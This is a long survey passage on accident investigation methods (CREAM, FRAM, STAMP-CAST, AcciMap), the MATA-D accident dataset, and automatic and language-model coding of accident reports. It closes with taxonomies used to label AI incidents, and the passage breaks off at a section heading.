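End-to-end driving software is hard to analyze with DREAM, but critics of causal classification make an objection that also applies to accidents among people. They argue that an accident can happen even when everyone and everything involved behaves as usual.

The American engineer Nancy Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, describes a hospital case of this kind. A nurse did not give a patient a medication before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted. But this type of surgery was new to the hospital and required the medication, and nobody had told the nurse. The physician and the nurse did not discuss it at their usual handover because it had never mattered before, and the electronic health record did not specify who should give it. Everyone thought someone else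 was giving it. This happened three times before anyone investigated it with Leveson's methods.

An analyst using CREAM would start with the nurse's omission ("timing, omitted") and look for its causes. But the nurse had done the same thing before earlier operations, when it was correct. It became dangerous because the surgery had changed while the handover, the record and the nurse's instructions had not. The critics therefore consider a wrong action a poor place to start, since it may be normal work that combined badly with other normal work. They add that an investigator who follows a fixed list of links back from the action can find only what is on the list.

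### Finding what the method lists

Hollnagel calls the problem with lists "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". In a 2009 paper of that name, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals and the assumptions behind them. All eight used complex linear models, in which several chains of events, or events and long-standing weaknesses, combine to produce an accident. The causes investigators found reflected those assumptions. Each cause then typically became a specific problem to fix, which the paper calls "What-You-Find-Is-What-You-Fix". In the hospital, an investigator who identified a nurse's forgetfulness as the cause would probably recommend a reminder for nurses.

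We can learn from a manual what its readers should look for, but not what they would have found with a different manual. Akhtar and Utne's study of ships gives a more concrete example. CREAM's tables kept the officers' drinking out of the causal trees, although the researchers still noticed it.

People do not always correct a bad model after an accident, either. Reiman and Rollenhagen point out that even a surprising accident can be explained in hindsight as consistent with what people already believed. Removing the list would not solve this because, as Hollnagel and Speziali write in their 2008 survey, nobody can begin an investigation with a completely open mind, and every method biases the search. They conclude that investigators should know what their method assumes.

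### The 2012 disclaimer

In 2012, Hollnagel added a disclaimer to his online introduction to CREAM, stating that "the method from my point of view is obsolete". He gave three reasons:

- CREAM studies how actions can fail, not how performance varies.
- It looks at only one component of the system, the human.
- It indirectly lends support to the concept of "error".

CREAM's tables support the point about failure well. Hollnagel uses "Safety-I" for the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong, and "Safety-II" for the view that it means as many things as possible going right. On the Safety-II view, people constantly adjust their work to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments usually succeed but occasionally combine to cause an accident. The tables have almost no place for them, or for other correct actions such as the refinery mechanic locking the valve.

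The criticism about the human component is harder to accept as it stands, because 28 of the 49 general causes belong to technology or organisations. But every causal tree starts from a human action, so the analysis includes a technical fault only if it helps explain that action. This is why the short signal block on the Williamsburg Bridge was hard to include.

Hollnagel's complaint about "error" is aimed mostly at his readers. He adds that CREAM does not really support the concept, "but no one seems to have noticed that". In *The Emperor's New Clothes*, Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001) had already advised people to avoid the term "human error" and to study the variability and control of performance instead.

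Hollnagel also rejected most of the method's name; only "analysis" and "method" still made sense to him. "Cognitive reliability" now seemed a misleading oversimplification, because the term implies that performance is the output of mental processes that each have a failure rate, as a pump does. He said his newer method, FRAM, was in a way "what CREAM could have been".

These reasons come from a change in Hollnagel's theory of how accidents happen, not from test results. He did not cite the disappointing predictions at Halden, or any accident that analysts had explained wrongly with CREAM. His verdict is therefore only as strong as the case for the new theory and the methods built on it.

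### Functions and control structures

FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, dates from 2004. Analysts first list functions, which are the activities the work requires, whether people, machines or organisations carry them out. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?*, explain that analysts describe each function by six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, time and control. They then judge how much each function varies in practice, link the functions, and look for places where the variations could reinforce one another. "Resonance" is an analogy with physics, where small, well-timed pushes can make a swing go very high. Finally, analysts find ways to monitor or damp the variation.

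Hollnagel (2008) drew such a network for an aircraft's jackscrew, a threaded rod that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The network has functions for lubricating the jackscrew, checking how loose it has become, replacing it, overseeing maintenance and designing the aircraft. The labels on the diagram include grease, expertise and high workload. The network has no root at which to place someone's wrong action.

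Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), also dates from 2004 and treats safety as a problem of control. Each part of an organisation is supposed to keep the parts below it within safe limits, and needs feedback to know whether it is succeeding. An accident happens when those controls are inadequate. In the associated method of accident analysis, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), analysts draw the control structure, from legislators and managers down to equipment, and then classify what went wrong with the instructions and feedback.

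The table below shows how the methods' results differ for the hospital case. The CAST row comes from Leveson's account, while the CREAM and FRAM rows illustrate what analysts might produce.

| Method | What the diagram contains | The missed medication |
|---|---|---|
| CREAM | An error mode and its branching causes | The nurse's omission, traced to missing information and an inadequate procedure |
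| FRAM | Activities and what each needs from the others | The new surgery has a precondition, "medication given", that no other activity reliably supplies |
| STAMP-CAST | Who directs whom, and what feedback returns | Nobody had clear responsibility for the medication, and nobody checked whether the patient had received it |

CREAM's tables contain entries for much of what Leveson found, including communication failure, inadequate task allocation and design failure. The missing check is harder to place among the antecedents, because it let the nurse's omission of the medication go unnoticed but did not cause it. The gap is obvious in a control structure, because an instruction goes out and no feedback comes back. FRAM is better at showing why the old routine had worked, since the earlier operations lacked the precondition.

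### Which events need a systems model

Four years before the disclaimer, Hollnagel still saw a use for CREAM. In their survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel and Speziali sorted nine methods by the kind of system in which each could explain an accident. They adapted two criteria from the sociologist Charles Perrow, coupling and tractability. A system is tightly coupled if it has little slack and a disturbance in one part quickly spreads to others. It is tractable if people know how it works and can describe it before it changes. A post office is tractable, but a hospital emergency department is not, because its activities change too fast for anyone to describe them completely.

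| | Tractable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Loosely coupled | Root cause analysis and three similar methods | None |
| Tightly coupled | CREAM, the Swiss cheese model, and MTO (the Swedish nuclear industry's usual method) | FRAM, STAMP |

A nuclear plant as a whole is tightly coupled and more or less intractable, so an accident involving the whole plant calls for FRAM or STAMP. But the regulator wrote in its preface that most incidents the industry investigates are less tightly coupled and more tractable, and named CREAM and MTO as suitable for them. It added that even less powerful methods are enough for many minor events. The preface and the survey differ slightly on how tightly coupled a system CREAM suits, but both describe it as mainly for tractable systems. Hollnagel and Speziali call CREAM a "borderline method" that could in principle work for intractable systems too.

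Hollnagel and Speziali suggest six questions for choosing a method. Three concern tractability: whether something similar has happened before, whether the organisation had response procedures, and whether people soon had the situation under control. The others concern coupling: whether the accident stayed within one subsystem, whether its consequences were familiar, and whether they were in proportion to the event that started it. "Yes" answers favour the simpler methods. The subway collision would get several, because similar accidents had happened before and this one involved a single stretch of track. The Hawaii alert would do badly on the coupling questions, since one officer's choice from a menu alarmed a whole state. Hollnagel and Speziali acknowledge that investigators have to answer from an early, informal understanding of the event. An investigator who mistakes an unusual accident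 for a routine one may therefore choose a method that confirms the mistake.

Other older models have had similar defences. The Swiss cheese model, which James Reason published in 1990, represents an organisation's safeguards as slices of cheese and an accident as the moment when their holes line up. Critics called it simplistic and too general. In *Good and bad reasons*, Larouzee (2020) answered them with a "critique of the criticism" and concluded that the model is still relevant.

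### Leveson's disagreement with Hollnagel

Leveson agrees with Hollnagel that chains of events explain too little. She thinks causation in complex systems is often circular, as when a physician prescribes a treatment, sees its effect and adjusts the prescription. She also denies that root causes exist. But in *Safety III* (2020), a long critique of his two books on Safety-II, she rejects much of the theory behind his disclaimer.

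Hollnagel and Leveson disagree most deeply about whether causes can explain the outcomes he calls emergent. Hollnagel holds that some accidents emerge from combined variations in such a way that explaining them causally is inappropriate, and perhaps impossible. Leveson replies that "emergent" means only that something arises from the interactions of the parts, and that people explain such things all the time, such as the weekday traffic jams on a Seattle motorway. If she is right, investigators still need to look for causes and for the interactions among them.

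She also argues that FRAM still treats an accident as a sequence of events, in which one outcome leads to the next and resonance merely describes what happens between them. She found no formal definition of functional resonance in the two books and no accident explained by it. Few examples exist elsewhere. Hulme and colleagues found four journal articles published by mid-2018 that had applied FRAM to accidents.

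Hollnagel faulted CREAM for considering only people, and Leveson finds the same fault in Safety-II, because its central idea, that people adjust how they work, cannot account for a tank that corrodes. She doubts that it even covers all human behaviour, and asks what a driver is adjusting when he daydreams and fails to notice that the car in front has stopped. DREAM does include an entry for daydreaming.

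Leveson is less convincing about Hollnagel's claim that things go right and wrong in much the same way. She writes that she can't tell what this could mean without an example, but her hospital case seems to be one. The nurse behaved as before, with a different result. Leveson would answer that the surgery was new and investigators should look for what changed. She also draws the opposite lesson from routine success, since leaving out the medication had always been safe and this gave everyone false confidence that it still was.

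Her criticism also weakens the 2008 survey's case for CREAM. She rejects the idea that engineered systems can be intractable, arguing that engineers could not build a car or an aircraft without understanding how it works. Hollnagel gave a suburban railway as an example of a tractable system, and she replied that a modern, computer-controlled one is not simple at all. The survey used tractability to separate CREAM's accidents from FRAM's, so it loses that criterion if she is right. Both writers are also judging methods that compete with their own. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the core arguments in this and two related debates have barely changed over the years, which suggests that some issues are still unresolved.

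### How consistently analysts use the systems methods

Better theory would be of limited use to investigators if each of them drew a different diagram of the same accident. There is little evidence on whether this happens. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) lists only three earlier studies of how consistent or accurate the systems methods are, and none covered FRAM.

One of the three, *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018), compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Two used STAMP and two used AcciMap, in which analysts place contributing factors on levels from government down to equipment and draw lines between them. The causal factors in the two STAMP analyses overlapped by 65%, and those in the two AcciMap analyses by 38%. The overlap between the two methods was only 8%.

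That last figure is the most direct evidence for "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find", because it comes from applying different methods to the same accident. It counts against the systems methods as much as against CREAM, since they too lead analysts to particular kinds of cause. But some of the difference must come from the analysts, and with only two analyses per method, another pair of analyses could have produced quite different percentages.

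The 2023 experiment was much larger, with thirty safety practitioners analysing the collision in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. They used AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches the contributing factors to a network of tasks. They repeated the work four weeks later. The researchers supplied the factors in advance, along with a finished control structure for CAST, so the analysts only had to place the factors and then link or classify them. The researchers compared each person's two analyses, and also compared the analyses of ten of the more experienced practitioners with one another. In the table, 1 indicates identical analyses and 0 indicates no relation between them. The first column gives means and the second medians.

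| Method | Agreement with own earlier analysis | Agreement with other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

All of these fall well short of 0.8, which the researchers classed as strong. Analysts agreed with each other most when using STAMP-CAST, perhaps because its ready-made control structure and short list of failures left them less to decide. Most participants were new to the methods, and they had only half an hour of practice with each method and an hour for each analysis, so experts might agree more. But real investigators also have to find the factors and draw the control structure, which gives them more to disagree about.

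The results for AcciMap's lines are the most relevant to CREAM, because drawing them means deciding which factor influenced which, without a list of permitted links. In a typical comparison, an analyst reproduced 57% of another's decisions about which level a factor belonged to, but only 27% of the other's lines. People were not much more consistent with themselves, as on average 36% of the lines they drew in the second session matched ones from the first. Another earlier study, of AcciMap in healthcare, found similar variation among three teams, which drew 15, 21 and 31 links for the same case. Even if the third team had drawn all 15 of the first team's links, more than half of its own would have had no match in the first team's analysis.

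Letting analysts link factors freely is therefore a weakness of AcciMap, and a list of permitted links might reduce their disagreement. It is unknown whether it does in practice, because the seven-coder test of DREAM did not measure agreement on links. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* nevertheless recommends changes that would make AcciMap more like CREAM, including a scheme for classifying factors, and software that prompts analysts to choose the relationships between them.

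A fixed scheme also makes it easier to compare many accidents. Of the 73 articles that Hulme and colleagues reviewed, 43 used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts unsafe acts and the conditions behind them into a fixed set of categories. The reviewers could therefore calculate how often each category occurred across accidents. For STAMP-CAST they could count types of control failure, because CAST has a short list of them. For FRAM they summarized each study in words. FRAM analysts name the functions afresh for every case, so one hospital's network may contain "give medication" and another's "prepare patient for surgery". To count how often the same activity contributed to harm in a thousand hospitals, somebody would first have to build a classification that groups these names.

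## Databases of coded accidents and automatic coding, 2013 to 2026

Between 2013 and 2015, researchers at the University of Liverpool and their colleagues built the Multi-attribute Technological Accidents Dataset (MATA-D), using CREAM's fixed vocabulary to count causes across 238 major accidents from 1953 to 2013. About two thirds of the accidents happened in the oil, gas and chemical industries, and most of the rest in nuclear power, construction and aviation. Moura and colleagues, who took their refinery example from this dataset, also considered HFACS and a list of error-promoting conditions from another reliability method. They chose CREAM because its categories are not specific to one industry and already separate people, technology and organisations.

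Each accident has one row with 53 columns. A 1 means that Moura, Beer and colleagues observed the factor in the investigation report, as they explain in *MATA-D*, the notes published with the data. Forty-nine columns are the general causes in CREAM's fourteen groups. The other four are the broad headings for error modes (wrong time, type, object and place), which make up a fifteenth group. An action that came too early and one that never happened therefore both count as "wrong time".

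### What the 238 reports contained

| Factor | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design failure | 157 | 66% |
| Inadequate quality control | 144 | 61% |
| Inadequate task allocation | 143 | 60% |
| Equipment failure | 131 | 55% |
| Inadequate procedure | 105 | 44% |
| Insufficient skills | 86 | 36% |
| Insufficient knowledge | 84 | 35% |
| Maintenance failure | 83 | 35% |
| Wrong place (error mode) | 75 | 32% |
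| Observation missed | 37 | 16% |
| Distraction | 14 | 6% |
| Fatigue | 7 | 3% |

At least one organisational factor appears in 95% of the accidents, a technological factor in 82% and a personal factor in 57%. Only two accidents have personal factors alone.

These proportions are very different from Baxter's, whose pilots mostly described distractions and missed observations. Part of the difference must come from who wrote the reports, since a commission that spends months on an explosion can examine contracts, drawings and training records that a pilot never sees. The frequencies therefore depend on how accidents were investigated as well as on how they happened. They also cannot be used to estimate how much a design failure raises the risk of an accident, because the dataset has no plants that ran safely. If inspectors would find some design failure at two thirds of all refineries, the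 66% would not be evidence that design failures make accidents more likely.

Moura and colleagues emphasize the association between design and human error. A design failure accompanied 73% of the wrong actions and 74% of the failures in observation, interpretation or planning. Since design failures are common throughout the dataset, the 74% should be compared with the rate in accidents that had no such mental failure. The published totals imply design failures in 84 of the 113 accidents with a mental failure (74%) and 73 of the 125 without one (58%). The difference is real but moderate, and weaker than the 74% alone suggests. Moura and colleagues also write that design failures appear to trigger errors of reasoning and diagnosis. The percentages alone can't support that claim, but the refinery explosion does, because the investigators' account explains how the badly designed valve misled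 the operator.

### From a causal tree to a row of ones and zeros

The refinery explosion's row has ten 1s and 43 0s. It includes the design failure, the ambiguous information and the wrong reasoning, but not the chain that Moura and colleagues traced between them. Ten factors could form 90 different one-way links, and the row is the same whichever of them the investigators found, so two accidents with different causal chains can have identical rows.

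A 1 can also stand for several events. "Maintenance failure" at the refinery covers both the lack of preventive maintenance that made pumps keep breaking down and a pipe blocked by scale. "Wrong reasoning" covers the operator's belief about the wrench and a second mistake. When workers unbolted a line, some flammable material escaped for a few seconds and then stopped. The operator concluded that the pump had lost its pressure, but scale had blocked the flow. A causal tree would link the blocked pipe to the second mistake as an antecedent and leave it unconnected to the first, whereas the row shows only that maintenance failure and wrong reasoning occurred together.

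The 0s are ambiguous too, as in the Norwegian road data, because a 0 for fatigue may mean only that nobody asked about sleep.

Moura and colleagues kept a written description beside each factor, so a patient reader could work out many of the links, but statistical methods use only the 1s and 0s.

### Looking for patterns afterwards

Moura, Beer and colleagues (2017) used a self-organising map to search the table for groups of similar accidents. This technique, which the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen developed, arranges complicated data on a flat grid so that similar cases lie close together. Every point on the grid has its own list of 53 values, one for each factor. The software first assigns each accident to the point whose list is nearest:

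v = the point i that minimises ‖x − mᵢ‖

Here x is the accident's row and mᵢ is the list at point i. The software then replaces each point's list with a weighted average of the accidents assigned to it and to its neighbours:

new mᵢ = Σⱼ nⱼhⱼᵢx̄ⱼ / Σⱼ nⱼhⱼᵢ

In this formula, nⱼ is the number of accidents at point j, x̄ⱼ is their average row, and hⱼᵢ is a weight that shrinks with the distance between the two points. Repeating both steps pulls similar accidents together. The map settled after 111 rounds, and the researchers divided it into four clusters:

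| Cluster | Share of accidents | Most common number of factors | Leading factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 9 | Task allocation (95%), design (85%), quality control (81%), procedure (79%) |
| 2 | 24% | 2 | Task allocation (68%), design (51%) |
| 3 | 16% | 8 | Equipment (95%), design (87%), quality control (80%), skills (77%) |
| 4 | 26% | 2 | Equipment (87%) |

The map seems to have separated the accidents partly by how many factors each one had. Its distance measure makes this likely. The distance between two accidents is the square root of the number of factors that only one of them has, so a factor that both lack counts as a match, just as a shared one does. Two accidents with two factors each and none in common differ on four factors, while two with twelve each differ on eight even if they share eight others. Accidents with few factors therefore tend to be grouped together, whatever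 their causes.

A short list may mean a simple accident or a brief report. The reports behind MATA-D ranged from a few pages to 494, and this variation alone can create associations between factors. Suppose 100 thorough reports each have an 80% chance of mentioning a design failure and the same chance of mentioning wrong reasoning, while 100 brief reports have a 20% chance of mentioning each. Even if the two factors are independent within each group, about 68% of all the reports that mention wrong reasoning would also mention a design failure, compared with 32% of those that don't.

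Moura and colleagues found more specific patterns by overlaying the maps for individual factors. In part of cluster 3, actions at the wrong time overlapped with incomplete information but not with any failure of observation, interpretation or planning. They suggest that poor displays led to some of these errors. This is a sensible lead, and someone could check it by rereading the reports to see whether the operator had relied on the display. The overlap shows only that both factors were present somewhere in each accident. A link in a causal tree is stronger evidence because the analyst has already asked how the factors were connected in that particular accident. Moura and colleagues used their patterns to build a checklist for reviewing risk studies, which needs less certainty because a reviewer loses little by considering an irrelevant combination.

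### A classifier trained on MATA-D

An experienced analyst needs about three days to read and code a 200-page accident report. In *Identification of human errors and influencing factors*, Morais, Yung and colleagues trained a classifier to do this in about a minute. Their classifier, from the early 2020s, was the state of the art before researchers turned to large language models for this work.

Morais and colleagues used the 106 MATA-D reports that were publicly available. Their software reduces each report to a "bag of words", a list of which words it contains, after removing common ones such as "the" and cutting the rest to their stems. For each of the 53 factors, a support vector machine then learns to distinguish reports the experts had marked 1 from those they had marked 0. Morais and colleagues trained the software on 85 reports, tested it on the other 21, and repeated this with ten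 random divisions.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all yes-or-no answers that were right | 86% |
| Precision | Share of the factors it assigned that the experts had also assigned | 60% |
| Recall | Share of the experts' factors that it found | 46% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 52% |

The accuracy figure overstates how well the software finds factors, because an average accident has only about seven of the 53. In these tests, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published totals, is about 0.44. The software missed more than half of the factors the experts found, which is hard to reconcile with Morais and colleagues' claim that its accuracy is comparable to that of human experts.

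They then tried it on two new reports, which the expert behind the original dataset coded without seeing the software's answers. One concerned the Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people, and the other an explosion that killed nine on a Brazilian oil production vessel in 2015. The table shows how many of the expert's factors the version trained on all the reports found:

| Type of factor | Lion Air | Oil vessel |
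|---|---|---|
| Error modes, observation, interpretation, planning | 2 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Other personal factors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Technology | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Organisation | 7 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

The classifier was best at factors that are common in MATA-D. For the oil vessel it found inadequate procedure, maintenance failure, quality control, design failure and task allocation, all among the eight most frequent factors. Listing those eight without reading the report would have produced seven correct factors and one wrong one. For Lion Air it found faulty diagnosis but missed distraction, ambiguous information, communication failure and excessive demand. Its one false alarm was psychological stress.

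The software did worst on error modes and mental functions, where a CREAM analysis begins, so its output could not have started a causal tree. Morais and colleagues attribute much of this poor performance to rare factors, for which the software had few examples. Keeping only the 13 most common factors raised precision and recall by only about five percentage points. Training on similar reports did not reliably help either. For example, the version trained on 16 NTSB reports, mostly about aviation, found ten of the oil vessel's 18 factors, twice as many as the version trained on all the reports.

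More reports might have improved these scores, but the method could never have recovered the links between causes and effects, because a bag of words discards word order. It represents "the alarm distracted the operator" and "the operator distracted the alarm" identically.

The Lion Air case also shows how narrow CREAM's single software entry is. The aircraft's flight-control software may have misled the pilots, but the expert entered 0 for "software fault" and 1 for "design failure".

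### Language models and the nine questions of G-SHARE

Language models take account of word order, and they can work from written instructions with few or no coded examples. *G-SHARE* (Xiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied one to 266 short reports from Chinese nuclear plants. It turned the industry's nine-step diagnostic guideline into a series of questions, such as whether the person acted intentionally and knew the likely consequence, whether a procedure existed and was correct, and whether the person had enough training. The answers lead through a decision tree to one of seven categories, and a final check corrects answers that contradict the tree.

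An expert with more than 15 years' experience coded 30 of the reports for the test. The macro-F1 score in the table is the average F1 across categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The first row is a baseline that ignores the reports.

| Method | Correct, of 30 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "violation" | 23 | 0.22 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 23 | 0.34 |
| Language model, category in one step | 17 | 0.34 |
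| Nine questions, first prompt, no repair | 1 | 0.13 |
| Nine questions, first prompt, with repair | 15 | 0.30 |
| Nine questions, improved prompt, with or without repair | 25 | 0.61 |

Most of the improved prompt's gain came from its rules for telling similar categories apart. Accuracy in judging whether a procedure existed rose from 60% to 97%. The repair step was needed for the first prompt, whose answers contradicted the decision tree in 87% of cases, but made no difference to the improved one.

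Still, answering "violation" every time would have given 23 correct answers, only two fewer than the model's 25. The macro-F1 score is also fragile, because the negligence category had only one report. If the model had called that report a violation, the score would have dropped from 0.61 to 0.35. Xiao and colleagues did obtain 0.35 in another run with all the components of the improved prompt. The system labelled 262 of the full 266 reports as violations.

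"Violation" is so common partly because the Chinese guideline defines it broadly. James Reason uses the term only for deliberate acts, but under the guideline it can also apply when a person did not intend to break a rule, if a correct procedure existed. The category therefore overlaps with what other schemes call slips, lapses and mistakes, and does little to explain why anyone departed from the procedure.

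All five errors began at early questions. In two cases the model got wrong whether the person knew the consequences, and chose "violation" where the expert had chosen "deliberate sabotage". The other three were the only cases of "management deficiency", and the system missed them all. The procedures in those cases were defective, but the reports, some just 30 characters long, only implied this. Xiao and colleagues observe that the model tends to attribute the error to the operator when a defect is implicit. This is the most serious kind of mistake for a tool meant to help a plant learn from events, because the plant would retrain someone and leave the bad procedure in place.

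The expert's codes also violated the guideline's decision tree in four of the 30 cases, and the researchers revised the answers to individual questions to make those cases fit.

### Finding the evidence in ConstructCIE

G-SHARE gives each report one category. *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets models a more detailed task, using 530 reports of American construction accidents. The model has to name the type of accident, identify broad and narrower causal factors, and copy the words that support most of them. In one report, a worker riding in the cargo area of a van was hit by loose tools and left paralysed. The correct answer includes "unsecured work tools" under work equipment and the missing seats and belts under protective equipment. Two construction-safety experts coded every report independently and agreed closely, then settled their remaining differences.

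One of the best models, Qwen3.5-27B, identified the type of accident with an F1 of about 98%. After 30 worked examples, its average score for causal factors was 76% when an answer needed only the essential keywords and 48% when it had to match the experts' wording exactly. Exact-match scores were highest for plainly stated facts, such as the severity of the injury (98%), and low for the condition of the workspace (23%) and of protective equipment (13%).

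The model rarely invented evidence; only 2% of its errors were passages that did not occur in the report. About half were real passages that the experts had not marked as evidence for any factor, and most of the others included too many words or too few. Because some categories overlap, the model sometimes put the right evidence under a neighbouring heading. This accounted for 18% of errors when the researchers asked about one factor at a time, but 6% when they asked about all the broad factors together. Human coders might also confuse categories less often if they saw the whole list at once.

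Managerial factors appear in only 6% of these reports, while 95% of MATA-D's accidents have an organisational factor. The gap probably comes from how detailed the reports are, since construction firms are unlikely to be that much better managed than refineries. The construction reports are brief summaries and MATA-D's are mostly full investigations, so even a model that coded the summaries perfectly would find few organisational causes.

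Nguyen and colleagues tested no commercial models and none larger than 70 billion parameters. The strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better, but the same information would still be missing.

### Which systems reconstruct links

Neither G-SHARE nor ConstructCIE produces a causal tree. G-SHARE's nine answers form a chain, but it shows how the model reached its category rather than how the event happened. ConstructCIE's hierarchy places unsecured tools under equipment because they are a kind of equipment problem, but it does not connect the tools to the injury.

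*Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (Yapi, Latouche and colleagues, 2026) divided French accident reports into single facts and trained models to label each as part of the work situation, an unfavourable condition, the accident event or a consequence. The best models, trained only on construction accidents, reached about 86% balanced accuracy (the average across the four roles), but did worse on one company's own reports. The roles give a rough order, since conditions come before the event and consequences after it. But if a report mentions a wet floor, poor lighting and two falls, the roles don't show which condition contributed to which fall.

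In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) tested links directly by asking models to extract facts from 300 NTSB accident narratives and connect them with two kinds of arrow, "contributes to" and "results in". A link counted as correct only if both ends, the kind of arrow and its direction were right.

| Model | Narratives | Best F1, facts | Best F1, links |
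|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) | 300 | 32% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 35 | 51% | 35% |

Both models did worse on links than on facts, as expected, because a link requires two correct facts and a correct connection between them. Both models are small, and the larger one did much better, so the low scores don't show that language models in general can't do the task. The reference answers contain 3,763 facts but only 467 links, fewer than two per narrative.

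Nanyonga and colleagues describe much higher figures from Xiang and colleagues, who built a causal graph from 343 NTSB reports and found that 98% to 100% of the links they checked were accurate. That measure doesn't count the links a system misses. If a report supports ten links and the software finds only two, both correct, its accuracy is 100% but its recall is 20% and its F1 is 33%. Xiang and colleagues also gave their models the NTSB's statement of probable cause, in which the investigators had already done much of the tracing.

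Without such help, a model may supply a link that is plausible but wrong. In one example from *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026), a language model was asked to explain an explosion on a ship with an intoxicated crew member. It attributed the explosion to alcohol vapour, but the cause was propane. When given records of similar accidents, the system identified the propane. Such records can also mislead, because they favour the usual explanation and investigators most need help with unusual accidents.

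*SafeSceneReason* (2026) provides material for harder tests by converting American investigation reports into graphs of evidence and chains of reasoning that a reader can trace back to the source. Some systems therefore reconstruct links, but none of the studies described here tested whether a model can follow the links CREAM permits and stop where the evidence runs out. G-SHARE's repair step suggests that fixed rules could catch some impossible answers, but the alcohol vapour would pass any rule that allows a flammable gas to cause an explosion.

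## Labels for AI incidents and agent failures, 2020 to 2026

Professional investigators wrote many of the accident reports that language models have been learning to label. Public records of AI failures usually begin with a news article, whose author has rarely seen the system's logs or training data. The classifications built on these records therefore describe harms in more detail than causes.

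The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts reports from anyone and covers near misses as well as alleged harms. By 2026 it held at least 1,600 incidents, the number classified in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The database's editors expect reasonable people to classify the same incident differently, so they let outside groups contribute their own taxonomies. Its *List of taxonomies* has three, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of them covers the whole database.

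### Labels for harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University built a taxonomy of harms. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* counts a harm only if it is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. It separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm. Annotators record the sector, who was harmed, how badly, and whether the harm affected some groups more than others.

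One field in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* concerns causation. Annotators state whether the technology's behaviour can be linked to the harm, and can answer "maybe". The field connects the system's behaviour to its effects, whereas a CREAM analysis traces that behaviour back to its causes. If hospital software ranked an urgent patient too low, CSET's annotators could record the injury and its connection to the ranking, but not why the ranking was wrong.

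Two annotators classified each incident independently, and others reviewed their work. CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so more than four fifths of the present database lacks these labels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes the framework as an illustration of what annotation can achieve, not a complete solution.

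### Labels for technical causes

In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) use the more ambitious Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) to try to infer technical causes from public reports. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always known. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal to judge which technology the system probably used. Finally, the annotator uses the goal, the technology and the earlier incidents to infer likely failure causes, such as "concept drift", where conditions change after a system has learned from older data.

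Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", attach the passages that support it, and explain their choice. This keeps the reasoning that Busse found missing from accident records. It also shows how much of the classification is inference. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of labels were only potential. If every goal label was known, about 61% of the labels for technologies and causes were potential.

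Incidents had an average of 3.78 technical causes, but annotators did not record which causes led to others, though four causes could have up to 12 one-way links among them. The procedure may also repeat old mistakes. If annotators wrongly blame biased data for several translation failures, that explanation looks more likely for the next one.

Annotators using GMF labels can also stop one step too early. They attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", which roughly means unrepresentative training data. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that better records might show, for example, whether the instructions to human raters had biased the feedback used in training. If so, the instructions would be an antecedent of the labelled cause and would lead to a different repair.

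### Entity, intent and timing

The third taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Three of its fields are called causal, and the AI Incident Database gives these counts:

| Field | Incidents with each value |
|---|---|
| Entity presented as the main cause | AI 699, human 281, other 8 |
| Intent | Unintentional 560, intentional 416, other 12 |
| Timing | After deployment 958, before deployment 22, other 8 |

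The timing field is nearly useless for incidents. People usually notice harm once a product is in use, so 97% of the cases have the same value, even though the mistake that caused the harm may have happened years earlier.

The MIT annotator has to pick one main cause in the entity field, even when "Human" and "AI" describe different points in the same causal chain. "Human" includes people who choose poor training data, and "AI" includes systems that generate harmful content. If a chatbot insults users because its developers chose poor data, both values are right. In CREAM's terms, the choice of data is the antecedent and the insult is the consequent.

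That annotator is a language model. The MIT researchers have spot-checked its output and corrected the tool, but they have not completed a systematic validation and advise readers to treat trends as indicative. In the counts above, 42% of incidents are labelled intentional, compared with 51% in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. The difference may come from newer incidents, since the researchers report that the intentional share has risen each year, or from changes to the tool.

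### The OECD's reporting framework

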